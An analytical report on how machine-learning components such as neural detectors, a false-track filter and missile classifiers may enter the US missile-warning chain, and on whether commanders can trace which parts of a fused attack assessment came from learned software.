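# Machine Learning in Missile Warning: Tracing Learned Judgments Through a Fused Attack Assessment

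## How sensor reports become an attack assessment

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether they threaten a country or its forces, and telling its leaders in time for them to act. The United States does this with the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), a network of infrared satellites, ground radars, processing stations and command posts. Contractors have begun to develop machine-learning software for parts of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites a 2024 Northrop Grumman project for the US Space Force that aimed to reduce false missile tracks. Developers fit such software to recorded examples instead of writing out every rule, and they may struggle to explain a particular output. This raises the question of whether, when officers tell a commander that an attack is under way, anyone can say which parts of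 that judgment came from learned software.

A learned component is software that engineers trained on data using machine learning, rather than building it from rules or physical models they wrote themselves. A fused assessment is a single judgment about an event or attack that people or computers assemble from several sensors and processing steps. Source attribution means knowing which sensor and processing component produced a judgment. Strategists often use "attribution" to mean working out which country fired a missile, which is a different problem.

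US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, set out the American missile warning procedures in unusual detail in SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction issued in September 2011. In 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation that had filed a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), the institute's director, quotes the instruction at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that a later one may have superseded it. Parts of it are certainly out of date. It describes the Defense Support Program, a satellite series dating from 1970, and the Space Force retired the last two of those satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The order of the steps still matches more recent official descriptions.

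### Following one launch

An intercontinental missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how American officers would spend that time. The figures are a scholar's unofficial reconstruction, and the right-hand column of the table below follows from the sequence.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Sensor evidence so far |
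|---|---|---|
| About 1 | A satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to warning teams | Infrared |
| About 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence that the threat is real | Infrared |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers | Infrared |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options | Infrared |
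| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack | Infrared and radar |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | Infrared and radar |
| About 17 | The president gives the Pentagon an order | Infrared and radar |
| 27 to 30 | Warheads begin to detonate | |

A satellite can pick out a rocket's exhaust only while the engines burn, which Blair puts at four to seven minutes. The military's general term for this technique is overhead persistent infrared, and the main satellites that use it are those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). One sighting of heat is a detection. When software or an operator judges that a series of detections comes from one object and estimates its position and motion, the result is a track. Two satellites viewing the object from different angles, known as stereo coverage, can fix its position in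 three dimensions. In 2011, Strategic Command required full stereo coverage of a region before crews could rate their satellite warning there as green.

Relay stations on the ground pass the data to the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) assigns the station to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has to analyse, characterise and validate the data before passing them on. Hayes, citing SI 534-16, notes that the station also fuses data into event reports. The station therefore does a first round of fusion before any warning message leaves Buckley, and the people further along the chain work from the fused data.

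A communications squadron at the same base forwards the messages to correlation centres. Track correlation means deciding which detections or tracks from different sensors belong to the same object. A mistake can make one missile appear as two, or two as one. Duplicate messages carry a similar risk. In the 2011 architecture, each message travelled over both a fast everyday link and a slower link that was more likely to survive an attack. The correlation centre's communications processor had to discard the second copy so that the centre would not process the same report twice. It also kept a journal of the messages it handled.

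Six ground radars, in Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Alaska, Greenland and England, also serve ITW/AA. They come in later than the satellites and measure the radio echo from the missile instead of its heat. Confirmation by two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar, is called dual phenomenology. The system depends on this confirmation. According to Space Operations Command's directive, the satellites' warning outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". A second sensor adds assurance only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's.

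In Blair's sequence, officers may notify the president as early as minute four and lay out response options by minute ten, while radar evidence arrives between minutes ten and fifteen. Until then, the warning depends on infrared data alone and on whatever software at Buckley turns that data into an event report. If any of that software is learned, the warning depends on it more in those first minutes than later, because there is no radar data yet to check its output against.

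The reports converge at the Missile Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, also in Colorado. According to U.S. Space Forces–Space's *Missile Warning Center*, its crews combine data from satellites and ground sensors around the clock for US Space Command. (In 2011 the mission belonged to Strategic Command.) *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026) reports that the center processed more than 7,700 missile events, or roughly ten a day, and 190 space launches under the commander who left in May 2026 after about two years. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East account for much of that traffic. Crews must therefore be able to pick out an attack on North America, which they have never seen, from thousands of real launches that threaten other people.

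A person makes the attack assessment. For North America, this is the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace. Under SI 534-16, the commander must validate, characterise and assess any aerospace threat to the continent and warn both governments. A missile and space staff correlates the event and makes a recommendation. Other regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and Strategic Command takes over an assessment if the responsible command cannot make one.

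People have long checked these judgments by asking the source. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, an account from the 1980s, describes a NORAD command director who contacted sensor sites worldwide as soon as launch data came in, while the Pentagon opened a conference with the main command posts. This form of source attribution works well for checking a sensor, because the site can report whether its radar is healthy and what the operators see. It is less useful for checking software, since the crew at a site may not know how a program that someone else trained reached its result.

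NORAD sends the warning to the president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian prime minister and the chief of the Canadian defence staff, among others. Blair's timeline then gives the president up to seven minutes to deliberate. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best if the United States is to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Either way, nobody has time to reconstruct how the warning was produced after it arrives. A commander can therefore know that a learned component shaped the judgment only if that information comes with the warning or is available beforehand.

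### Detection, discrimination and notification

SI 534-16 divides warning into three roles. Detection means identifying a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against a background of known satellites and noise like the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means analyzing events to separate those with threatening characteristics, such as location and direction of travel, from those without. Notification means sending those results to command centers, by voice or from computer to computer.

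Strategic Command wrote that each role can adjust its rate of anomalous reports, but that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". If a crew or a program requires stronger evidence before it reports, it will miss or delay some real launches. If it accepts weaker evidence, it will report more sunlight and fires as missiles. This tradeoff applies to human operators, hand-written rules and learned classifiers, but the balance a learned classifier strikes depends partly on its training examples, as well as on a threshold that someone set and can look up.

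The definitions also allow a machine to issue the first notification, since under detection the "sensor system and or operator" may generate and release it. Later reporting in The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) suggests that automation can handle some notices of short-range launches that threaten neither the United States nor its allies, while longer-range weapons and direct threats require human analysis. Agahi likewise describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming information.

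A notification has to give command centers the characteristics of the event, which SI 534-16 lists as "who, what, when, and where". The list does not include how the system reached that description. It is a minimum, and the actual message formats may well carry more, but a system could satisfy the definition without passing on anything about the software behind a judgment.

### Strategic and theater warning

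The American system uses two standards of proof. Strategic warning concerns attacks on North America and other events that bear on nuclear decisions, and SI 534-16 repeatedly requires it to be "unambiguous". Theater warning serves forces and allies within range of shorter-range missiles. Those missiles arrive quickly, so theater commanders adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which provides the fastest possible report while "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". False reports are more tolerable in theater warning because a soldier who takes cover needlessly loses a few minutes, while a president who acts on a false strategic warning may start a nuclear war.

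Release procedures reflect the difference. In peacetime, an operator in the theater system had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile message. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander could reduce that to one. If a false report went out, the unit had to send a cancellation at once and announce it over a voice conference.

Hayes objects to the word "unambiguous", arguing that real information is normally degraded and that a system that assumes otherwise is "likely often misleading if not delusional". The criticism has force, since the same instruction acknowledges that anomalous reports will never disappear. But Space Operations Command denies that satellites alone can meet the standard, which suggests a more charitable reading in which the standard applies to the combined product and individual inputs may be doubtful. On that reading,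 fusion removes the ambiguity. This is a sensible design, but it means a commander may receive a firm conclusion with little trace of the doubtful inputs behind it.

Theater and strategic warning are less separate than their standards imply. The Theater Event System, which carries theater warning, is formally not part of ITW/AA. But in 2011 the same satellites and control station fed both, though theater and strategic data went out over separate networks. Hayes infers that a data-quality problem in the shared equipment could affect both missions at once.

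Learned software would make this concern more serious. Engineers might tune a detector for theater use, where a missed missile kills people and a false alarm does little harm. If the shared ground station also used that detector for strategic warning, it would have a false-alarm rate that nobody had accepted for nuclear decisions. Separate thresholds would largely solve the problem, and the station may well have them, but the public cannot tell whether it does. Classifying missiles by type also matters because the assigned type, according to SI 534-16, "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A misclassified missile can therefore trigger the wrong response even when the detection was correct.

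### Which sensor, which software, and was it learned?

Source attribution involves separate pieces of knowledge. A person may know which sensor detected an event but not which software processed the data, or know the software's name but not whether its makers wrote its rules or trained it.

The Space Force's new ground system, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), processes data from the infrared satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley, which uses various applications to fuse data from military and intelligence satellites, accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations in September 2025, according to a notice from Space Operations Command. The Space Force plans for it to support the 2nd Squadron's round-the-clock warning mission by early 2027. In Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, a programme manager says that when a SBIRS satellite registers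 a hit, FORGE can correlate it with information from a ground radar.

The sensors here are a SBIRS satellite and a radar. FORGE runs separate applications on a common framework, but Sodders does not identify the one that would match the hit to the radar data. Neither Sodders nor the acceptance notice mentions machine learning. The official description would fit a match made by either a geometric test that an engineer wrote decades ago or a model trained last year.

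An officer on duty may know much more than an outside reader. To answer all three questions about a particular warning, though, the officer would need the message or its log to identify the application and its version, and someone would have to keep a list of which versions are learned. The version matters because FORGE will keep changing, so a log entry that gave only "FORGE" as its source would refer to different software from one year to the next. FORGE's managers told Sodders that, by design, their work on it should never be finished, and Space Systems Command, which is developing it, has started another prototype phase to draw in more ideas from industry.

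The message journal in the 2011 architecture could presumably show which site sent a report and when, but it would not show how the data was processed before the site composed the report. Suppose a learned filter discards most detections as noise and a conventional program tracks the rest. A label naming the tracking program as the source of the track would be correct, but it would omit the filter that determined which detections the program received. A useful record has to cover the earlier processing steps as well as the last one.

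### What secrecy hides

Several redactions in SI 534-16 bear directly on these questions. Strategic Command withheld the ten measures it uses to score theater warning, the source of the infrared data that the theater system processes, part of its definition of a typing error, and the procedure for continuing strategic warning if both main control stations fail. Hayes adds that no current public figures show how many events crews detect and dismiss each day, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

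The public record on learned software is even thinner. Space Operations Command's 2022 directive gives the 11th Squadron the job of developing "novel applications" and trying out experimental solutions. These could easily include machine learning, but the directive does not state that they do. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems, and they expect warning systems to use it for fusing sensor data. They base this on Strategic Command's stated priorities, hints in official documents and AI companies' work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is a reasonable inference about direction, but a research partnership at a weapons laboratory is weak evidence about the software in a warning centre, and nothing they cite identifies a learned component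 in ITW/AA.

What the Pentagon wants is easier to document. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software to fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the tool should produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving data, for use by analysts or in fully automated workflows. The request for proposals describes a product in which one number would summarize the combined output of many sensors and models, but it isn't evidence of what is in service.

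Someone inside the system probably knows which software runs where. The Missile Warning Center controls changes to the ITW/AA network, which U.S. Space Forces–Space values at $1.8 billion, and by 2011 Strategic Command had configuration boards and a dedicated office to control the network's architecture. An organisation that approves every change should have a list of what it approved. It is not publicly known whether that list marks learned components, or whether a crew could connect it to a single warning in the few minutes it has.

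## Learned detection and false-track filtering in satellite data

Most of the public evidence about machine learning in missile warning concerns the software that processes infrared satellite data. This software must find a few bright pixels among clouds, sunlight and sensor noise, then judge which moving points are missiles. Learned components can do either job. The Space Force has paid for a learned filter to remove false tracks, and the company that writes FORGE's processing software says the version now in use at Buckley contains machine learning.

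### From infrared frames to tracks

A satellite's infrared sensor produces a sequence of images, or frames. The main American warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, so each pixel covers a large area of ground and a rocket appears only as a point of light, often dim.

Conventional software first estimates how bright each part of the scene would be without a missile, using neighbouring pixels or earlier frames, and subtracts this background. It then reports a detection wherever the remaining brightness exceeds a threshold, set as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. If frames measure 128 by 128 pixels and the noise follows a normal curve, a threshold of four standard deviations would produce about one false detection every two frames. A threshold of five would produce about one every 200 frames, but it would also miss more dim missiles. Real scenes are harder because sunlit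 cloud edges create bright spots much more often than a normal curve predicts.

Next, the software links detections over time. It predicts where a moving object should appear in the next frame, looks for a detection nearby, and declares a track after enough matches. This removes most random noise. If a frame of that size contains a false detection 2% of the time, and a match must fall within a 5-by-5-pixel window, noise will produce a match in the next frame about three times in 100,000. The remaining false tracks therefore tend to come from physical sources that persist or seem to move, such as fires and sunlight on clouds. Raising the detection threshold removes few of these, since they can be as bright as a missile.

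Some older methods combine these steps. *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019), an Air Force master's thesis, describes filters that process a whole sequence of frames at once. This helps separate a moving object from the background but takes a lot of computing power. Large salvos also remain difficult. In its September 2026 request for fusion software, the Pentagon complains that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, according to Peck.

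### Replacing the threshold with a neural network

A neural network can perform background removal and thresholding together. It scores each pixel in a frame by how likely it is to belong to a target. Ordinary code then groups the high-scoring pixels into detections and sends the tracker a list of their positions and times. The tracker receives the same kind of list from other detection methods, so nobody could tell from the list alone whether a network was involved.

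Sinn traces learned detection to a 1989 paper that proposed a neural network in place of a conventional image filter. Interest faded after the mid-1990s and returned with deep learning in the 2010s. Sinn's experiments used simulated satellite footage, and the most promising network reached 90% and 88% pixel accuracy in two of them. Pixel accuracy can be misleading for this task, because a program that labelled every pixel in a 128-by-128 frame as background would miss a one-pixel missile and still be right about more than 99.99% of the pixels.

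Stumpp, Byrne and George ran a more informative test in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023), counting targets instead of pixels. They had no public archive of real satellite data, so they used an Air Force simulator to generate 700,000 frames as a satellite in geosynchronous orbit would record them, each with one artificial target. After removing faulty frames they had 420,000, and they built their benchmark from 161,000 of the harder ones, in which the target's strongest pixel was at most 25 times as bright as the standard deviation of the area around it. Nine of the ten networks they tried learned the task, and the table gives five of those nine.

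| Network | Targets detected | False detections per 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| DNANet (ResNet-18 version) | 81.7% | 2.0 |
| LSPM | 82.3% | 2.8 |
| ALCNet | 82.4% | 4.9 |
| IAANet (MobileNetV2 version) | 82.8% | 16.6 |
| AGPCNet (ResNet-18 version) | 84.3% | 12.0 |

The networks found almost every target with a ratio above 10, but their detection rate fell rapidly towards zero below 5. They differed much more in their false detections. AGPCNet would find two more targets in every hundred than LSPM but produce more than four times as many false detections, a trade that Stumpp and colleagues call unacceptable.

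These rates come from small frames. At the same rates, a full image with a hundred times the area would contain between 2 and 17 false detections, so a network's detections still need to pass through a tracker. Every test frame also contained a target, so the test does not show how the networks behave on empty scenes, which make up nearly all real imagery. Stumpp and colleagues did not run conventional detectors on their benchmark and relied on earlier research for the claim that networks do better. Newer networks have probably improved on these numbers, but they will still have to trade missed targets against false alarms.

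They found that changing the confidence threshold on a trained network's output had little effect on its results. With a conventional detector, an engineer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold and estimate how many more targets the detector will miss. With these networks, training had largely fixed the balance between false alarms and missed targets, so anyone who wanted a different balance would have to retrain the network or choose another. A log used for source attribution would therefore need to identify the trained network as well as the threshold, because the threshold alone would explain very little about why the software reported a detection.

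It can also be hard to tell learned software from engineered software. ALCNet combines a contrast calculation that people designed by hand with network parts that come from training. It should count as learned because its output depends on fitted values, though a description that mentioned only the contrast calculation would be accurate but incomplete. ALCNet is also the smallest of the networks, with 370,000 fitted values, which makes it the best suited to a satellite's limited computers. Stumpp and colleagues think detection may have to run in orbit. If a satellite then sent down only its detections, crews on the ground would have no image to check them against.

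A network can also affect a warning after it has correctly detected a missile. Stumpp and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to estimate where within a pixel the target lay. Its average error was about 0.08 of a pixel, 72% lower than that of a standard method. Trackers calculate speed and heading from these positions, so a learned component could influence the predicted impact area even if everyone agreed that the launch was real.

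### The Space Force's false-track filter

Engineers can instead leave detection and tracking unchanged and add a learned filter after them. The best-documented American example is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, the Northrop Grumman project that Agahi cites.

The project began in 2022 as an entry in "Fight Tonight", a Space Systems Command competition for staff ideas that could help the force quickly. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintained the SBIRS satellites and their predecessors, won with her team and received $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. Sodders (2023) gives the official account in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. McCorvey's team expected new satellites and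 new conflicts to add to this workload.

The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false in real time. A single pixel has no speed, so the filter must work on detections the tracker has already linked. Sodders says it would fit into the existing system without disrupting its algorithms, which also suggests that it would be added at the end of the process. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found that it could remove 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event.

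Unlike the academic detectors, this filter learned from real data. The official account refers to operational logs, and C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, also reports training on real-world data. Real logs include kinds of clutter that a simulator's designers might never think of. But somebody has to decide which logged tracks were missiles, and if those labels come from past crews' decisions, the filter may learn the crews' mistakes. A simulator avoids this problem because its users know where they put each target.

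The filter also needs retraining as new weapons appear. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET that the company would add new or modified foreign missiles to the training scenarios. Until it does, how the filter treats an unfamiliar missile depends on how closely the missile's track resembles those of older ones. Retraining may also change how the filter treats familiar tracks, so a log would need to record the filter's version.

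Sodders gave January to March 2025 (the second quarter of fiscal year 2025) as the target for operational acceptance. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that operational use would start in 2025, and said the filter would apply to tracks from SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. SBIRS has other sensors in elongated orbits that cover the polar regions, and by Reim's description the filter would not process their tracks.

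The filter is documented as a funded project with a successful trial, but there appears to be no public notice that it entered service. The Space Force does publicise some acceptances of this kind. Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture* announces one for a different SBIRS upgrade, a set of mobile ground stations. The lack of a notice for the filter is therefore evidence of a delay or cancellation, but only slight evidence, because a $5 million software change might go in without an announcement, and because the Space Force is replacing the SBIRS ground software with FORGE and may have moved the idea there.

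### How much the trial could prove

The official figures are hard to reconcile with other counts of missile launches. If 6,500 potential events a month include 1,200 false ones for every real one, only about five are real. But Shafran reports 7,700 missile events in about two years at the Missile Warning Center, or roughly 320 a month. The periods differ, and Shafran reports a 76% surge in operations during the later one, but even without that surge the center would have handled about 180 a month. According to *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), Iran launched more than 150 missiles at Israel in a single night in April 2024 and nearly 200 that October. At five real events a month, the April attack alone would equal more than two years of launches.

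The sources probably count different things. Space Systems Command may have treated a barrage as one event while the Missile Warning Center counted each missile. The center also receives reports from sensors other than SBIRS. Or the 1,200 false alarms may belong to an earlier stage of processing than the 6,500 events. At 320 launches a month, 1,200 false alarms per launch would mean about nine every minute, which software could handle but a crew could not.

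What the filter would achieve depends on how the 6,500 monthly events are interpreted. The table compares two interpretations, each with the 80% cut applied. The second uses the number of real launches from the later period, so the comparison is only rough.

| | Official ratio of 1,200 to 1 | Missile Warning Center's rate of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Real events a month | about 5 | about 320 |
| False events before filtering | about 6,495 | about 6,180 |
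| False events after filtering | about 1,300 | about 1,240 |
| False events left for each real one | about 240 | about 4 |

On either reading, crews would have far fewer tracks to examine. With the official ratio, though, more than 99% of the tracks that passed the filter would still be false, so passing it would be very weak evidence of a missile. With the other, about one in five would be real. An officer would need to know which case applied to judge how much confidence to place in a track that had passed the filter.

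The claim that the filter discarded no real event also needs care, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks among the 100,000. If the sample had the official ratio, it contained about 83. If the filter has a chance *p* of discarding each real track, the chance that it discards none out of *n* independent tracks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 83 tracks the result is 3.6%, so the trial would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a filter that discards as many as one real track in 28.

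The developers may well have included many more real tracks than that, since it makes sense to collect rare examples when training a classifier. With 10,000 real tracks and no losses, the upper limit would fall to 0.03%. A limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 real tracks, which would take 50 years to collect at five a month but less than a year at 320 a month. The same result could therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the missing number of real tracks.

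Even with a large sample, the calculation assumes that tracks are independent and resemble those the filter will process later. A hundred missiles of one type from one launch area are not a hundred independent tests, and no sample can include a weapon that nobody has yet fired. The official account also leaves out whether the team tested the filter on tracks kept out of training. If the developers chose the cut-off score using the same 100,000 tracks, they could have set it just low enough to keep every real one, and the perfect record would partly result from that choice.

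The danger varies with the kind of attack. If a filter missed 3.6% of missiles at random, crews would still see almost all of a 200-missile salvo and would have no doubt that an attack was under way. If the filter missed a lone missile, there would be no others to alert them. A salvo of an unfamiliar type could also go unnoticed, because a filter that misjudged one of those missiles would probably misjudge the rest for the same reason.

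### Hidden tracks and flagged tracks

The Space Force and its contractor describe the filter's effect on the operator's screen differently. In Sodders's 2023 account, the filter is meant to reduce the number of false events that operators see. McCorvey wants to minimise what an operator "has to read, evaluate and understand", leaving only the final decision. Stengel, by contrast, told C4ISRNET that the system will still show operators tracks that do not look like real missiles and let them decide. He said the software assists people and that he had never heard of anyone replacing them.

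Both accounts could be true of the same product. The filter might hide tracks that are almost certainly false and flag the doubtful ones, or it might move unlikely tracks to a secondary list. The design may also have changed during development. But if Stengel's description applies to every track, the filter only sorts tracks and does not reduce the number an operator has to consider. The official trial result, however, was an 80% cut without "discarding" real events, which implies that the software discards something.

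When software flags a track, the operator can see from the flag that a learned classifier made a judgment, and the flag could include the classifier's version and score. Hiding the track instead leaves nothing on the screen to label. At the official rates, an 80% cut would remove about 170 tracks a day. The system could log them for later study, but a crew in the middle of an event would have no reason to check the log.

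Operators begin their checks only after an alert sounds, so they cannot catch a real missile that the filter has already removed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, Chief Master Sgt. Kyle Mullen explains that an audible alert sounds when something looks like a missile. One operator then checks its trajectory and profile, and a second experienced operator beside them verifies it. This is a good defence against a false track that reaches the crew.

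A filter that hides some tracks also affects the ones it lets through, although they may look the same as they did before it was installed. To be accurate, labels would have to identify the tracks that passed the filter as well as those that failed.

Operators can correct a classifier's judgments only about data they can see, and some experimental evidence supports keeping doubtful data in front of them. Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, built a dashboard for infrared satellite data that combined a false-data filter with a probabilistic classifier, a tool for comparing tracks with past ones, and recommendations about which data to examine. They trained it on synthetic data and tested it with six Space Force satellite operators in a simulated real-time scenario. The operators and software together characterised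 the data more accurately than the software alone, and the operators' responses indicated that the dashboard was more usable than their current systems. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and the accuracy result doesn't show whether the operators did better with the software than they would have without it.

Flagging tracks instead of hiding them leaves the crew with the workload that motivated the project, and that workload is likely to grow. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists plans for four new high-altitude satellites with more sensitive sensors than SBIRS, 24 to 36 satellites in medium orbit and more than 600 in low orbit, some of which will relay data. SBIRS has ten satellites and hosted sensors. Stengel expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. A fivefold increase in false tracks would cancel out an 80% reduction,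 so pressure to hide tracks will probably increase.

### Machine learning in FORGE

FORGE provides the best public evidence that learned software is already in operational use. SciTec, which develops FORGE's data-processing applications, announced the September 2025 delivery to the 11th Space Warning Squadron in *Space Force Operationally Accepts SciTec's Revolutionary Missile Warning System* (2025). Matt McHugh, a SciTec executive, listed image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack" among what the company was delivering. He said they were dramatically increasing the system's sensitivity, so it could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

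SciTec is promoting its own product here, and the wording predates the delivery. Another SciTec executive, David Simenc, used almost the same phrase in *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*, a Breaking Defense post that SciTec sponsored about a year after winning its first contract in August 2022. The phrase may describe the company's general design more than the version the squadron accepted. Space Systems Command's notice of the same delivery mentions better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, but not machine learning.

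The official silence does not contradict SciTec, though, and a contractor would be taking a risk if it publicly invented a feature of software its customer had just accepted. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some learned software now runs in the 11th Squadron's system, but what it does is unknown. "Throughout the stack" might mean a neural detector, a false-track filter and a missile classifier, or only a trained routine for correcting sensor faults. Even if SciTec's statement is entirely true, it is not specific enough to show which part of any given track came from learned software.

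The statement also does not show that learned software contributes to the warning that would reach a president, because the 11th Squadron supports theater operations and intelligence. Simenc expected FORGE to enter strategic operations in 2026, but Sodders's article on FORGE gives early 2027 for the 2nd Squadron, which runs the strategic mission. If the Space Force keeps to the later date and includes the same learned components in the strategic version, they will enter the main warning chain within months. But it could require further tests or switch off some features for that mission.

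Simenc says in the sponsored post that the Space Development Agency, which is building the low-orbit satellites, has also reused some of FORGE's processing services in its own ground system. Reuse saves money and lets several programs benefit from the same testing. But if one of those services contains a trained model, the model's judgments could reach a command center under the names of two separate systems. A label that gave only the satellite and the ground system would not show that the judgments came from the same model.

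SciTec promises greater sensitivity, while McCorvey's project tries to cope with too many false tracks. These aims are complementary, because a more sensitive detector picks up dimmer missiles but also more clutter, which a filter can then remove. In a system that used learned software for both, the filter would be classifying tracks that existed only because a network had reported the detections. Training the filter on tracks from the old detector would be risky, because the new one may produce kinds of false tracks that are absent from the training data. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether FORGE is built this way.

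### Other nuclear-armed states

No public evidence of comparable detail appears to exist about missile warning in any other nuclear-armed state. Russia and China also operate infrared warning satellites and must contend with the same false signals from clouds, fires and sunlight, so they have the same reasons to want learned filters. They could also build them, because researchers have published the designs of the networks that Stumpp and colleagues compared, with open-source code for some, and simulated data can partly make up for a small archive of real launches.

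All of this suggests that other states could use learned detection, and perhaps that some will, but it is not evidence that any of them does. The American evidence exists because a Space Force command publicised a staff competition and a contractor advertised its work. States that publish less about their warning systems could have adopted the same methods years ago or rejected them, and outsiders would see little difference.

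## Learned classification and track correlation across sensors

After a track passes the false-track filter, software or an operator has to decide what type of missile it represents and whether a track from another satellite or a radar belongs to the same missile. Learned components can make both decisions. No public document shows them making either one in ITW/AA, although SciTec's phrase "AI/ML throughout the stack" could cover either. The published evidence comes from academic tests, mostly on simulated data.

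### What distinguishes one missile from another

While the engines burn, an infrared satellite can measure how a missile's brightness changes, how long the burn lasts and how the track curves. Larger engines usually give off more heat, and the brightness dips when one stage burns out and the next ignites. Burn time helps identify a missile because it differs between designs. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that a long-range missile burns for three minutes. It also discusses figures from presenters at the consultancy Booz Allen, who allowed about five minutes for boost and ascent together, and seven to eight for a North Korean missile.

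A classifier cannot use a missile's full burn time until the engines stop, though, so an early type label depends mainly on brightness and trajectory and may change. In Blair's timeline, warning teams report their initial confidence about four minutes after launch, when a slow-burning missile may still be under power.

After burnout, a missile separates into a warhead, an empty booster and smaller debris. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow light pieces more than heavy ones, so they all follow nearly the same path and a classifier needs data other than trajectory. A radar can record a high-resolution range profile, which shows how strongly the parts of an object reflect along the radar's line of sight. It can also detect small motions, such as the regular wobble of a spinning warhead. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) cites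 more than 150 works, many on measuring these motions. Another Chinese article, *基于改进鲸鱼算法和BiGRU的弹道目标HRRP识别方法* (2025), describes a neural network that processes range profiles in both directions to classify ballistic targets in mid-flight.

A range profile changes with the angle from which the radar views the object. In tests on three datasets, classifiers that received this angle as an input outperformed those that did not (*High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, 2026). An aircraft flies nose first, so software could estimate the angle from its track. A warhead or spent booster in space can point in any direction, so its track is less useful for estimating the angle.

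### An early neural network for finding warheads

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked on a learned solution to the debris problem in the 1990s. *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* (Resch, 1998) describes the resulting network, which was for the infrared sensor on an interceptor missile, not for a warning system. The sensor would view the pieces from about 100 km away, about 30 seconds before impact. At that range each piece appears as a single pixel, and a small hot fragment can look as bright as a large cool one.

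The network relied on a dense warhead cooling more slowly than an empty booster. Every 0.3 seconds for three seconds, the software measured each piece's brightness in two infrared bands and compared it with the average brightness of the other pieces. A time-delay neural network, which takes in the current measurement and the previous six, then scored the piece as a warhead, booster, attitude control module or separation debris. A separate network had already picked out fragments of hot solid fuel.

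Resch simulated 90 scenarios, and repeatedly trained the network on 89 and tested it on the other. The network identified the warhead in 97% of cases. It misclassified about 35% of separation debris as a warhead at the early measurements and about 5% by the later ones. A system that could not wait three seconds would therefore have produced many more false warheads. A simpler network without the time delays did worse, and when the piece was a warhead, none of its four scores was clearly higher than the others.

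Missing 3% of 90 warheads means missing about three, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to about 9%. A more serious limitation is that the scenarios appear to vary the motion, temperature and trajectory of a single missile design. Leaving one scenario out tests the network on a familiar missile tumbling in a new way, so its performance on an unfamiliar missile remains untested. Resch recommended further tests with real flight data.

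### Why a score is not a probability

A modern classifier usually computes one raw score for each class it knows. It then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, normally with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for type *k*, and *n* is the number of types. Suppose a classifier that knows three missile types gives a track raw scores of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If training had made every raw score twice as large, the percentages would be about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Both versions choose the same type for every track, so they make the same mistakes, but the second expresses much more confidence. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether either set of percentages can be read as probabilities.

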